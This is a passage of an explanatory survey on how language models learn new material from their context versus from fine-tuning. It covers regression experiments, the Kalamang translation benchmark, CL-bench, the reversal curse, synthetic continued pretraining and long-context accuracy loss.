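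In one task, the player knows its position in a 9-by-9 room and must find an invisible key and then an invisible door. There are 81 × 81, or 6,561, possible layouts, and the training histories covered fewer than 2,000. With its weights frozen, the transformer started badly on a new layout and improved over repeated attempts until it played close to optimally. A transformer trained only on expert play mostly failed to improve, which suggests that the first transformer's ability to improve came from training on histories that showed a player getting better.

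The transformer also needed fewer attempts than the programs it had learned from, though the programs reached slightly higher final scores. Laskin and colleagues attribute the speed-up partly to how they made the records. The original programs ran many players in parallel, and the transformer learned from each player's history separately. They got a similar gain from a single player by keeping only every tenth attempt, which made progress in the record faster than the player's actual progress.

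Sceptics, including Byrnes, doubt that the transformer acquired a learning algorithm in any broad sense, and the design gives them good reasons. There is very little to learn in each room. A network that has seen many layouts needs only a search routine and a memory of where the rewards were, and choosing one layout out of 6,561 takes about 13 bits of information. The transformer also saw only a moving window of recent attempts, and it needed two to four of them in the window to learn well. Because older attempts dropped out, its learning could not compound, and by the 900th attempt it could use only information from the last few.

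The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a simpler task, choosing among ten slot-machine arms. During training, the odd-numbered arms were the better ones 95% of the time, and the researchers reversed this for the test. The transformer still did nearly as well as the algorithm it had imitated, so it had learned more than a preference for odd arms. But that algorithm is a short formula based on how often each arm has been tried and what it has paid, so it is much easier to copy than training that changes millions of a network's weights.

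### Rules outside the training range

Most of the regression tests used new rules from the same distribution as the training rules. Garg and colleagues also changed the inputs. When they placed the query in a region with no examples, the error after 40 examples was still only 0.004. When they tripled the size of all the inputs, that error rose from 0.0006 to 0.58, while least squares still made no error.

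That failure is compatible with gradient descent, because a step size that suits one range can be far too large for another. Tripling every input and output in the worked example makes a single step give a prediction of 81 instead of 18. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) avoids this problem by changing the outputs while keeping the spread of the inputs the same, which gradient descent can handle. A trained 12-layer transformer did much worse than gradient descent on the changed problems. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) found a similar gap on prompts altered to push the transformer towards a chosen wrong answer. The further that answer lay from the normal range, the more the transformer's predictions differed from those of least squares on the same prompts.

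*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that accuracy is almost perfect within the training range but collapses after a moderate shift. It attributes the collapse to the architecture, in part because attention can concentrate on a few examples when the query requires all of them.

Other work suggests that training data matters at least as much. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) represented each rule as a direction in ten-dimensional space and trained transformers only on rules within a certain angle of a fixed direction. When the angle was below about 120°, the networks did well on new rules within that angle and worse on rules outside it. Above 120°, they did about equally well on every rule, including rules pointing opposite to the fixed direction. With noise in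 the examples, the threshold rose to about 135°.

This shows that the same architecture can learn either a specialised method or a general one. However, the networks extrapolated less than the angles suggest, because in ten dimensions a 120° region contains about 94% of all directions and a 135° region more than 99%. They generalised fully only when their training region covered nearly all directions, but they had some success outside it once it reached 45°, which is less than 1% of directions.

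With few examples, the narrowly trained networks beat least squares on rules from their own region, because their training had already narrowed down roughly where the rule would lie. The statistically ideal method for a narrow region would never predict a rule outside it. Goddard and colleagues point out that the broadly trained networks could do so only because they had failed to learn that ideal method. A model that learns its training tasks perfectly might therefore be worse at learning an unfamiliar task from its context.

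More context can partly compensate when a task differs from the training data. In *A Framework for Quantifying How Pre-Training and Context Benefit In-Context Learning*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) proved that a well-built context can shift a one-layer transformer's output towards such a task. They also derived how performance depends on context length and on the statistical distance between the task and the training data.

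Nearly all of these shifts are from one linear rule to another. The main exception is the transformer that Garg and colleagues trained on small neural networks, which also learned linear rules, with an error of 0.01 after 100 examples. But linear rules are simpler than the networks it was trained on. A worker learning a new profession has to learn concepts more complex than the ones already mastered, and none of these experiments tested that kind of shift.

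### What a transformer can express and what training finds

The limit of roughly one step per layer applies to a single pass through the network. As one of Byrnes's critics argued, a model can go further by writing out its reasoning in a chain of thought. In the worked example, it could write "*w* = 1", read that on the next pass and write "*w* = 1.5", then "*w* = 1.75", and continue until the answer was as accurate as required. In principle, a transformer with fixed weights could run any learning algorithm this way, even a long one, as long as each step is simple enough for one pass and the context has room for the record.

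However, to imitate a network with a million weights in this way, the model would have to write down a million numbers after each update. One copy of the weights would fill a million-token window, and a million updates would take a trillion numbers. A practical method would need a much more compact record of what the model had learned, such as a good set of notes.

Training can also fail to find the procedure even when suitable weights exist. Garg and colleagues trained the same transformer on 50-dimensional rules in two ways. It hardly improved in 500,000 steps when they started with all 50 dimensions, but it came close to the best possible result when they started with five and gradually added more.

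It is therefore still unclear what training leads language models to do. Reinforcement learning that rewards long chains of thought might teach a model to build up an unfamiliar subject step by step, or it might only make the model better at recalling and combining what it already knows. The regression experiments can't distinguish these outcomes because their networks had to answer immediately, without writing intermediate steps.

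## Learning a language from one grammar book

To test whether a full-sized language model can learn something new from its context, researchers need a subject that isn't in its training data. Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) chose Kalamang, a language that hardly appears on the web. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, they gave models a Kalamang grammar book and asked them to translate sentences to and from English.

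### The Kalamang test

Kalamang has fewer than 200 speakers, most of them on the Karas Islands off the coast of Indonesian New Guinea. *True Zero-shot MT*, a newsletter article about the test, lists other reasons for choosing the language. Kalamang has no close relative with many speakers, so a model can't get by through relying on a similar language. It uses the Latin alphabet, which models handle well, and the community gave permission to use its data.

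The model receives a 500-page grammar by the linguist Eline Visser, a list of Kalamang words with English meanings, and 375 translated sentence pairs. Models with smaller context windows can use shorter versions of this material. According to *Cartridges* (2025), a version of about 50,000 tokens contains an overview chapter, a table of word parts and the whole word list, and a version of about 100,000 tokens contains the chapters most useful for translation.

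For comparison, Tanzer learned to translate Kalamang himself. He spent more than ten hours reading the grammar, then worked through the test over several weeks, consulting the sentence pairs and the internet. His results show what a diligent beginner can do with similar materials, well short of a native speaker's ability.

The score, chrF, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short strings of characters a translation shares with a reference translation. It gives credit for partly correct words and doesn't require a Kalamang speaker to judge the translation, but it penalizes grammatical errors only lightly. For example, one sentence in the book means "The dog has bitten the fish". The translation "The fish has bitten the dog" would still score above 70, both on chrF and on chrF++, a later version that also counts matching words and pairs of words.

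In the first tests, in 2023, every model did worse than Tanzer, and Anthropic's Claude 2 came closest. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in far more text, learned to translate into Kalamang about as well as a person with the same material. Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation* counted this among the field's regular claims of human parity. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) still describes Gemini's result as below the human baseline.

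Aycock, Stap and colleagues criticised the comparison on several grounds in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024). The test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, and a person could learn from them while taking it. In Google's evaluation, the human learner, who was not fluent, also rated both the model's translations and his own. Both models are now long out of date, but the researchers also asked what in the book the models had learned from, and that question still matters.

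### Explanations and examples

A grammar book states rules in prose and illustrates them with translated sentences. Aycock and colleagues separated the two. The examples and word pairs came to about 18,000 words, and the explanations to about 81,000. They gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper version of Google's model, and tested it on all 100 sentences. These are some of the chrF++ scores:

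| In the context | Words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Word list only | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Five example sentences for each word to translate | 900 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

For translation into English, adding the book's explanations to its examples did not improve the score. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than its examples alone, but a tidier version of the examples, with a word-by-word analysis of each sentence, scored within a point of the whole book. The best result in this table came from fewer than a thousand words, which software chose for their similarity to the words in the sentence being translated.

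Aycock and colleagues attribute the differences in scores to vocabulary. For each kind of prompt, they measured the share of distinct words in the correct translations that appeared in the prompt. This share accounted for 84% of the variation in scores for translation into Kalamang and 87% for translation into English. The whole book covered 46% of the Kalamang words, and its examples alone covered 41%. That difference would be enough to explain the 3.6-point gap in scores.

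Two of their comparisons fit this account poorly. The five sentences per word came from a larger set that covers the same share of the vocabulary, yet Gemini scored only 26.6 into Kalamang with the entire set in context, 12 points lower than with the five sentences per word. Selection evidently matters as well as coverage. When the researchers added the word list, the whole book also led to a score 3.6 points higher into Kalamang than the sentence pairs did, although it covered fewer of the words. That gain might come from the book's word-by-word analyses, which those sentence pairs lacked, or from its explanations. The gap is close to the smallest that most people would notice in practice.

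The explanations were also at a disadvantage when tested alone. They refer to numbered examples that the researchers had removed, and Visser wrote them for linguists rather than learners. Someone who knows where the verb goes but not the word for "fish" can't translate much. A fairer test would compare a word list alone with the same list plus the explanations.

The researchers repeated the test with Nepali and Guarani to check whether the result was specific to Kalamang. Both languages were already in Gemini's training data, and each test used over 1,000 sentences. Adding material from the Nepali grammar always changed Gemini's score by less than a point. For translation into Guarani, the whole grammar lowered the score from 26.6 to 22.2, while the examples alone lowered it only to 25.8.

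The explanations didn't help much with tasks more directly about grammar either. When Gemini had to label the parts of Kalamang words, it got 45.4% right with the book's examples, 40.1% with the whole book and 21.0% with the explanations alone. Adding a standardised list of grammatical features, such as the absence of a definite article, to the examples raised accuracy to 46.1%. Aycock and colleagues conclude that a model can use grammar if it comes in a suitable form, but a gain of less than a percentage point on 97 sentences is too small to rely on.

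Learning from an explanation requires more steps than copying from an example. A model that sees the sentence about the dog and the fish can reuse its words and word order in a sentence about a cat without working out a general rule. To use an explanation, the model has to find the relevant rule, recognise that it applies, and apply it to words it has just seen. The Kalamang results suggest that Gemini 1.5 Flash mostly copied from examples, but they don't establish that language models in general cannot learn from explanations.

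### Training on the same sentences

Aycock and colleagues also put the examples into a model's weights. They trained NLLB, a translation model with 1.3 billion weights, on the book's roughly 1,200 sentence pairs, which took an hour on one graphics processor. They fine-tuned Gemini on the same pairs too:

| How the model used the sentence pairs | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, in context | 26.6 | 33.1 |
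| Gemini, fine-tuned | 20.2 | 19.3 |
| NLLB, fine-tuned | 34.2 | 28.6 |

NLLB scored almost as well translating into Kalamang as Gemini did with the whole book in context. That is a good reason to use a small specialised translator, but it is weak evidence for weight updates, because the two models differ in much more than where the Kalamang is stored. A closer comparison is between two uses of Gemini, which did better with the sentences in context than after training on them. The researchers suspect that Gemini's extensive earlier tuning made this training less effective, and a different training method might have worked better. They trained only on sentence pairs, so the results don't show whether the book's explanations would have been more useful in the weights than in context.

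In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) later used training to try to improve a model's use of reference material for any language. Their prompts contained dictionary entries, a few similar sentences and two grammar passages. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights, to reproduce reference translations. They trained another copy by having it write its own translations and rewarding each one with its chrF score.

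On varieties of Romansh that both copies of the model had practised, the copy trained on reference translations scored 60 and the copy trained with rewards scored 52. On five unrelated languages that neither had practised, including Kalamang, the rewarded copy averaged 27, the original model 18, and the copy trained on reference translations only 9. Training on reference translations had apparently made the model worse at using unfamiliar material in its context. The rewarded copy still depended on that material, and its score for translating into Kalamang fell from 35 to 17 without it. The weight updates had made it better at using a dictionary and examples, but the Kalamang itself still came from the context.

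To see which material mattered, Šnajdr and colleagues repeated the training and testing, leaving out one type of material each time. The score for translating into Kalamang fell by about 8 points without the dictionary and 7 without the example sentences, but by only 1.5 without the grammar passages. This agrees with the earlier finding, even though this model had been trained with grammar passages. However, software picked those passages by how closely their text matched the sentence to translate, which is a poor way to find the relevant rule. These recent scores also come from a small model, so they are a poor guide to how a current frontier model would do.

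### Rules without examples

Petty and colleagues tested whether stronger models can work from rules alone. They invented pairs of languages and gave models the complete grammars but no example sentences. Each rule describes both languages. In an English and Japanese illustration, one rule puts the object after the verb in English and before it in Japanese. Others pair "the box" with *hako wo* and "open" with *akemasu*. To translate "I open the box", the model has to divide the sentence into phrases, reorder them and replace the words, which gives *watashi wa hako wo akemasu*. Each sentence has a known translation, so the researchers could require an exact match. They found that scores based on overlap with the correct translation, including chrF++, made the models look considerably better than they were.

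GPT-5 was almost always right on the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. It did equally well with three different word orders, including one found in fewer than 1% of the world's languages. There was nothing to copy, so it was following the rules it had just read. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew from hundreds of rules towards the several thousand needed for a human language. It also made more mistakes in sentences of over 20 words, and when only the target language marked person and number on its verbs.

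The most common errors were choosing the wrong word from the new vocabulary, inventing a word, and leaving a word untranslated. These are mostly failures to look something up, so even when a task consists of applying rules, much of the difficulty can lie in finding the right facts in a long text.

Contrary to Aycock and colleagues, Petty and colleagues conclude that models can use grammatical descriptions. Both results can be true because Petty and colleagues tested GPT-5, a newer and stronger model, and gave it rules that were closer to a computer program than to Visser's prose. Šnajdr and colleagues cite a similar study of constructed languages, in which models could learn from grammatical descriptions to some extent but had trouble with complex features.

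### New rules in a familiar language

People learning a job usually have to learn its rules and procedures in a language they already know. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Tencent and Fudan University that is unrelated to Continual Learning Bench, tests this kind of learning with 500 documents and 1,899 tasks. Experts spent an average of 20 hours on each document and its tasks. The documents average about 10,000 tokens and contain everything the model needs, so it doesn't have to search for information.

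| Type of task | What the model has to learn | Average of ten models | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | For example, the laws and past cases of a fictional country | 18% | 25% |
| Rule systems | A new game, programming language or kind of mathematics | 17% | 24% |
| Procedures | A product manual or a workflow | 19% | 24% |
| Discovery and simulation | Laws behind experimental data, or the workings of a simulated world | 12% | 18% |

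To stop models from relying on information learned in training, the experts invented material, altered real material, or chose specialised and very recent sources. When the researchers gave a model the tasks without the documents, it solved fewer than 1% of them. This confirms that the documents are necessary, but the model could still have learned some of their contents in training, because it would also have failed with only half the information a task required.

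This is because a task counts as solved only if the answer meets all of its yes-or-no criteria, which average 16.6 per task. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. GPT-5.1, the best of the ten models, solved 23.7%, so it may have met most of the criteria. It also judged all the answers, including its own. Human checkers found its judgements accurate more than 90% of the time in a sample of 100 answers, and two other models used as judges agreed with it at a similar rate, so it does not seem to have favoured itself.

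Claude Opus 4.5 followed with 21.1%, and the average was 17.2%. GPT-5.2 solved only 18.1%, although it is newer than GPT-5.1. More reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. All ten models date from 2025, so these scores are not a reliable guide to how current models would do. Dou and colleagues also tested no people, so their results don't show how far the models fell short of a competent reader.

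Among GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55% ignored something in the document, 62% misapplied something, and 35% broke a formatting instruction, and many did more than one of these. The better models tended to ignore less, but all ten models misapplied the material at about the same rate. In one task, a user asked for an urgent drone delivery of hazardous goods and told the model to use a nonexistent command to skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, but it then wrote a procedure without the airspace request that the manual required and never entered the drone's number or destination.

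Even within law, performance depended on the kind of task. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that involved finding and applying a legal provision, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. The models did much worse at legal advice, where they had to weigh evidence and decide which principles applied. Most models solved fewer than 15% of the tasks in new kinds of mathematics.

Dou and colleagues infer from the low scores in the last category that working out a rule from data is harder than applying a stated one. Their detailed results only partly support this. GPT-5.1 solved 31% of the tasks that used experimental data, more than its average for the whole benchmark. Lower scores on simulated worlds and observational records brought down the category's average, and a simulation can be hard for reasons other than having to discover its rules.

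A follow-up, *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (July 2026), applied twelve existing methods to the benchmark and found that they improved little on placing the whole document in the context. It also traced about 17,500 requirements back to the tasks and documents. The text stated 72% of them outright, and only 0.4% could not be derived from it. The models usually had the information they needed but struggled to use all of it correctly.

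### Facts and skills in the two tests

In both tests, models picked up facts from a text, such as the meaning of a word or the wording of a provision, although they missed more of them in longer texts. Their performance on skills depended on how much they had to combine. GPT-5 could apply a small unfamiliar grammar almost perfectly, and Gemini 3 Pro could recognise that a command was not in the manual, but performance was much worse when a task required dozens of rules or details at once. This is a practical problem for the weak claim, because a single error can make the whole result wrong, as it does in an invoice.

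The results offer little support for weight updates as the remedy. None of these experiments compared a model trained on the CL-bench documents with the same model given them in context. The Kalamang experiments did make this kind of comparison, using Gemini, and providing the material in context worked better than training on it. Training helped most clearly by making a small model better at using reference material in general, which a company can do before release.

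The results also do not settle Byrnes's thought experiment about an unknown science. Dou and colleagues say their benchmark tests whether models can apply reasoning abilities they already have to new knowledge. A fictional country's laws still rely on familiar ideas of evidence and contract, and the invented grammars still consist of nouns, verbs and clauses. A subject whose basic concepts were all new would be a harder test.

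Both tests also left out practice. Tanzer had weeks to get used to Kalamang, whereas the models had to translate each sentence from the reference material they were given. People usually become competent at a procedure by trying it, seeing what went wrong and trying again, and an agent that keeps notes on its mistakes could do something similar.

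## New facts placed in context and new facts trained in

A grammar book contains thousands of facts, so it is hard to tell what a model has done with any one of them. Other researchers have worked with single sentences. They either put a new fact in a model's context or train the model on it, then ask about the fact from a different direction.

### The reversal curse

Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that a language model trained on a fact in one order may be unable to answer a question that requires it in the other order.

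They used GPT-4 to invent facts about celebrities who don't exist, so the tested models could not have met them before. In one set of 30 facts the name came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In a second set the description came first. A third set gave each fact in both orders, to help the model learn that such sentences work both ways. With 30 paraphrases of every fact in each order, the training data came to 3,600 sentences. The largest GPT-3 model gave these results:

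| Order of the sentence | Trained in, question in the same order | Trained in, question reversed | In context, question reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% | 100% |

After training on sentences with the name first, the model was tested in the reverse direction and gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Larger training sets, other model sizes and different training settings did not help. The in-context test was much easier because the prompt contained the one relevant sentence and three worked examples. Success on that test shows that the model understood the relation, but not that it could have found the fact among thousands.

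The same thing happened with instructions, which are closer to skills. Llama models trained on instructions of the form "Answer this question with this answer" followed them more than 80% of the time, but less than 7% of the time when the instructions put the answer before the question. A firm that trained in the rule "Waive freight when the order exceeds $500" would be using the wording that failed, because the rule puts the action before the condition.

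As a possible explanation, Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" adjusts the weights to make B more likely after A but does not reward predicting A from B. When the sentence is in context, the question comes after it, so the question's tokens can attend to A and B equally well.

The effect also seems to occur in released models. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son. This is weaker evidence, since nobody outside OpenAI knows what was in GPT-4's training data.

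### What later training methods and models changed

Several training methods reduce the reversal curse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored zero. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised the reversal score of a model with a billion weights from almost zero to 50% by changing only its training data.

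These methods may work by teaching the fact twice, once in each direction. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that models do about equally well in both directions once they are trained on both orders. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared two kinds of training in which the model restores hidden words. Reversal succeeded only when the model had to predict the first-named entity as well as the second. The model appeared to store the two directions as separate entries rather than as one fact it could use either way.

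Recent large models have a different problem, which is recalling facts they have stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article up to the point where the answer appeared and asked for the answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first, they could not reliably answer direct and reversed questions about 25% to 33% of them. Reversed questions were harder than direct ones, but in multiple-choice tests the models recognised the right answer equally often for both.

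When the models could reason before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. However, *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that a model that invents a fact while reasoning is more likely to give a wrong final answer. These results do not contradict the original experiment, because facts in Wikipedia often appear elsewhere in many wordings, whereas a firm's private facts may appear only once.

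### The same documents in context and in training

Berglund and colleagues gave the model one relevant sentence in context but trained it on thousands. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made the comparison fairer by either fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or placing all the same documents in its context. With the largest datasets, however, they included only one document in eight in the context, because many facts appeared more than once and long contexts confused the model.

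Their invented facts used nonsense words. In a reversal test, the model might be given "femp are more dangerous than glon" and have to answer whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. In a syllogism test, it might be given that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, and have to infer that all troff are yomp. The most elaborate dataset disguised 110 real categories of animals and objects. "Gruds" are dogs, "abmes" are mammals and "rony" means warm-blooded. The training documents include the facts that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony, but the model has to infer that gruds are rony.

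The researchers gave each model several possible answers and counted the one it assigned the highest probability as its choice. On reversals of the celebrity facts, Gemini was almost always right with the documents in context. The fine-tuned model was almost always wrong, while the original model, which had never seen the facts, scored at about chance. Fine-tuning reduced accuracy on these reversals because the fine-tuned model always favored names that had come at the end of its training sentences. Putting the documents in context also worked better than fine-tuning on the nonsense reversals, by a smaller margin, and on the syllogisms, by a larger one.

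Context tends to suit facts that people will use in unpredictable ways better than fine-tuning does. An accountant's rule about discounts, for example, may come up when someone drafts an invoice, credits a return or asks which charges never qualify. With the rule in context, the model can work out how it applies in each case, whereas ordinary fine-tuning mainly teaches the model to continue sentences like those in the training data.

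Fine-tuning did better in some conditions. On the disguised categories, the fine-tuned model answered some reversals correctly, probably because it could infer the answers from related facts, as someone who has forgotten that eagles are birds might guess it from their wings. Putting the documents in context hardly helped when they said almost nothing about a category beyond the larger category it belonged to. A smaller version of Gemini did worse on syllogisms with the documents in context than after fine-tuning.

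Lampinen and colleagues also ran a preliminary test of whether models could learn a skill, in this case a made-up procedure for transforming mathematical expressions. One rule swaps the base and the exponent, so 35ˣ becomes *x*³⁵, and other rules cover sums and products. Learning in context worked better than fine-tuning when there were few examples. Extra examples barely improved the results in context, but fine-tuning kept improving with more. The researchers measured how much of the text matched the correct answer, which gives credit to wrong answers that look similar. The results are therefore only tentative evidence that practice helps fine-tuning more than learning in context.

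### Adding the inferences to the training data

The researchers improved fine-tuning by combining the two methods. Before fine-tuning, they asked a model to rephrase and reverse each sentence. They also showed it the whole dataset and asked it to write out what followed from each document. They added its outputs to the training data. The resulting model did much better than one fine-tuned on the original documents alone, and in many tests it outperformed the model given the documents in context.

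Weights can therefore hold the conclusions, but in this method the model reaches them by reading the documents in context. Someone also has to anticipate which conclusions will matter. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) found that the benefit did not extend to a second set of facts, which they trained into Gemini 2.5 Flash without adding any inferences. The model did no better on those facts than one with ordinary fine-tuning. They suspect that some of the earlier success came from added sentences that closely matched the test questions.

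They had more success teaching the model to reason about what it had stored. After training it on the facts, they showed it examples of useful reasoning and then rewarded correct answers. On syllogisms, the model did about as well as one with all the documents in context, and the ability carried over to the second set of facts. The model recalls the facts one at a time and writes them down, which puts them in the context window, where it can combine them.

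This was less effective when a question could be answered only by direct reversal. The model could propose a name, recall that person's description and check whether it matched, but it often got the check wrong. It scored much better than chance but well below the model with the documents in context.

### Stored experience and later goals

A related weakness appears when a model encounters information before it has a use for it. In experiments that the psychologist Edward Tolman described in 1948, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but went straight to them when they later became hungry or thirsty. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue that neural networks mostly lack this ability, and that a memory of specific experiences could provide it.

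One of their tests used 4,096 codebooks, each of which assigns a code to each of 40 symbols. They trained a transformer from scratch to recite the codebooks and to encode messages with them, but for some codebooks they left certain symbols out of the training messages. The model had stored the codes for those symbols, since it could recite them, and it could encode the symbols when the codebook was in its context. When it had only the codebook's name, it almost always failed to encode them.

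The researchers then supplied an earlier document containing the relevant codebook, mixed with irrelevant ones, and the model encoded the symbols well. Retrieval also solved a reversal test, but only if training had included documents that let the model practise using one part to work out another. Without that practice, it scored about 12% on the reversals and 6% on the codebooks. In a maze with 20 objects, retrieval helped an agent find the five it had passed but never had to look for, though far less reliably than the 15 it had practised finding.

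In all these tests, the researchers made sure that the supplied documents included a relevant one. They acknowledge that a real system might not find it, and suggest combining several methods. Training a model on likely inferences avoids the search but requires guessing future questions. Retrieval doesn't require this because it can happen after a question is asked.

### Turning a small library into a large one

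The best case for training facts in comes from giving the model far more text than the original documents contain. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, use linear algebra as an example, as Byrnes did. They expect that training on a few textbooks would not teach a model a new branch of mathematics well either. Models learn linear algebra from lecture notes, forum discussions and code as well as textbooks, so they are trained on each idea in many forms.

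Their method creates that variety artificially. A language model lists the people, places and concepts in a document, then writes about how each pair or group of three is related, with the document in view. The researchers applied it to 265 articles and short books totalling 1.3 million tokens, slightly too much for a million-token window. GPT-4 turned them into 455 million tokens, 350 times as many. They then trained Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion weights, on the result and asked it 4,609 multiple-choice questions, each with four options:

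| What Llama had | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Neither the documents nor extra training | 39.5% |
| Training on the 455 million tokens | 56.2% |
| Retrieval from the original documents | 60.4% |
| Both | 62.6% |

Training alone gave 80% of the improvement that retrieval gave, and the two together did slightly better than either. Training on the original documents left the model worse than before, and training on repeated paraphrases improved it much more slowly than training on generated text about relations. If one passage connects A with B and another connects B with C, the generated text can state the connection between A and C. Yang and colleagues describe the method as rearranging knowledge, since it cannot teach anything the documents do not imply.

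The method needed a much stronger model to write the training text. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a later account of the method, treats whether a model could learn from training text it wrote itself as a separate question. Llama was also weak at using text in its context. GPT-4 scored 86% with the right article in context, so a better model could gain more from the documents without training on them.

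Newer methods leave more of the work to the model being trained. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025), models chose their own ways of studying documents. A model with eight billion weights trained this way correctly answered 66% of a set of factual questions based on Wikipedia, about four times as many as after ordinary fine-tuning. The method reached only 26% on questions about company finances.

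*Cortex* has the model write questions that a given context would help answer, then uses context distillation to train the answers into added weights. After 50 factual changes in a row, a model with 14 billion weights kept 88.9% of the improvement the context had provided and 99.8% of its performance on other questions. That is far better than ordinary fine-tuning did in the earlier tests, though replacing facts that have changed raises further difficulties. As with the other methods, the model learns to use the facts only in ways its questions anticipate.

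### The fact that the search never finds

Yang and colleagues also made retrieval easy by naming the article and its author in every question, whereas people at work seldom know which document contains the answer. For 99.6% of the questions, the top eight results included at least one passage from the right article.

Retrieval software typically turns each passage and each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then selects the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. This works when the answer resembles the question. It can fail when a fact matters only because of another fact. Suppose someone at the invoicing firm asks, "What does Harlow owe on $1,000 of goods if it pays within ten days?" The search returns three records:

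| Record | What it shares with the query | Returned? |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who pay within ten days get 2% off goods | Payment, ten days, goods | Yes |
| Harlow's last order was for $1,000 of goods | Harlow, $1,000, goods | Yes |
| Harlow usually pays within ten days | Harlow, payment, ten days | Yes |
| Harlow joined the Brandt group in May | Harlow | No |
| Brandt companies have special prices and get no discounts | Only the general subject of prices | No |

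The model answers $980, but the correct amount is $1,000. It could have found the fourth record by searching for everything about Harlow, and then the fifth by searching for Brandt. But the three records it received seem to answer the question completely, so it has no obvious reason to search again. Returning more records would help in this example, but in a database of 4,000 pages, hundreds of other notes about discounts could rank above the one about Brandt.

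The firm could add "no discount" to Harlow's own record when Harlow joins the group. Like adding inferences to training data, this works only if someone sees the connection in advance.

Training might help here, because a model doesn't need to search for what its weights contain. When Yang and colleagues asked their trained model how American dentistry had changed, it used an article on the subject, although the question didn't mention the article. *Cortex* similarly argues for weight updates on the grounds that external memory may overlook experiences that are only indirectly relevant. But a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way on the five records might not connect Harlow with Brandt's terms, and a model trained to reason would still have to recall both facts.

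If all five records were in the context window, the model could connect them without a search or training, but the firm's full archive is too big to fit there.

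## Why accuracy falls as the context fills

Even if the firm's whole archive fit in the context window, the model might overlook Brandt's special prices because of context rot, the loss of accuracy on long inputs. How well a model can learn by accumulating experience in its context depends partly on how large this effect is and whether developers can remove it.

### Simple tasks in longer inputs

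The best-known evidence comes from Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a report on 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chroma sells a retrieval database, so it benefits if customers believe long inputs are unreliable. But it published its code, so others can repeat the tests.

A longer input often makes a task harder in ways besides length, so Chroma kept its tasks simple and varied the length. Several tests hid one sentence in a longer text and asked the model a question that the sentence answered. Models score almost perfectly on the usual version of this test, but in that version the question and the hidden sentence share words. Chroma wrote eight hidden sentences for each question, varying how closely their wording matched it. The better models could find all of them in short inputs, but as the text grew, accuracy fell faster for the sentences that resembled the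 question less.

Chroma also added sentences that almost answered the question. One question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the correct answer was to write every week. The added sentences gave a professor's advice, or the classmate's worst advice. One added sentence lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect was stronger in longer inputs. When they failed, Claude models often answered that they couldn't find the information, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. A firm's archive is full of near-matches, such as last year's discount or another customer's.

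A more realistic test used 306 questions about old chats. Each model answered them once with the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version. When asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and planting some tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't give the dates, although it did. Reasoning before answering helped with both versions but did not close the gap. The short version also removes the need to search for the relevant parts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

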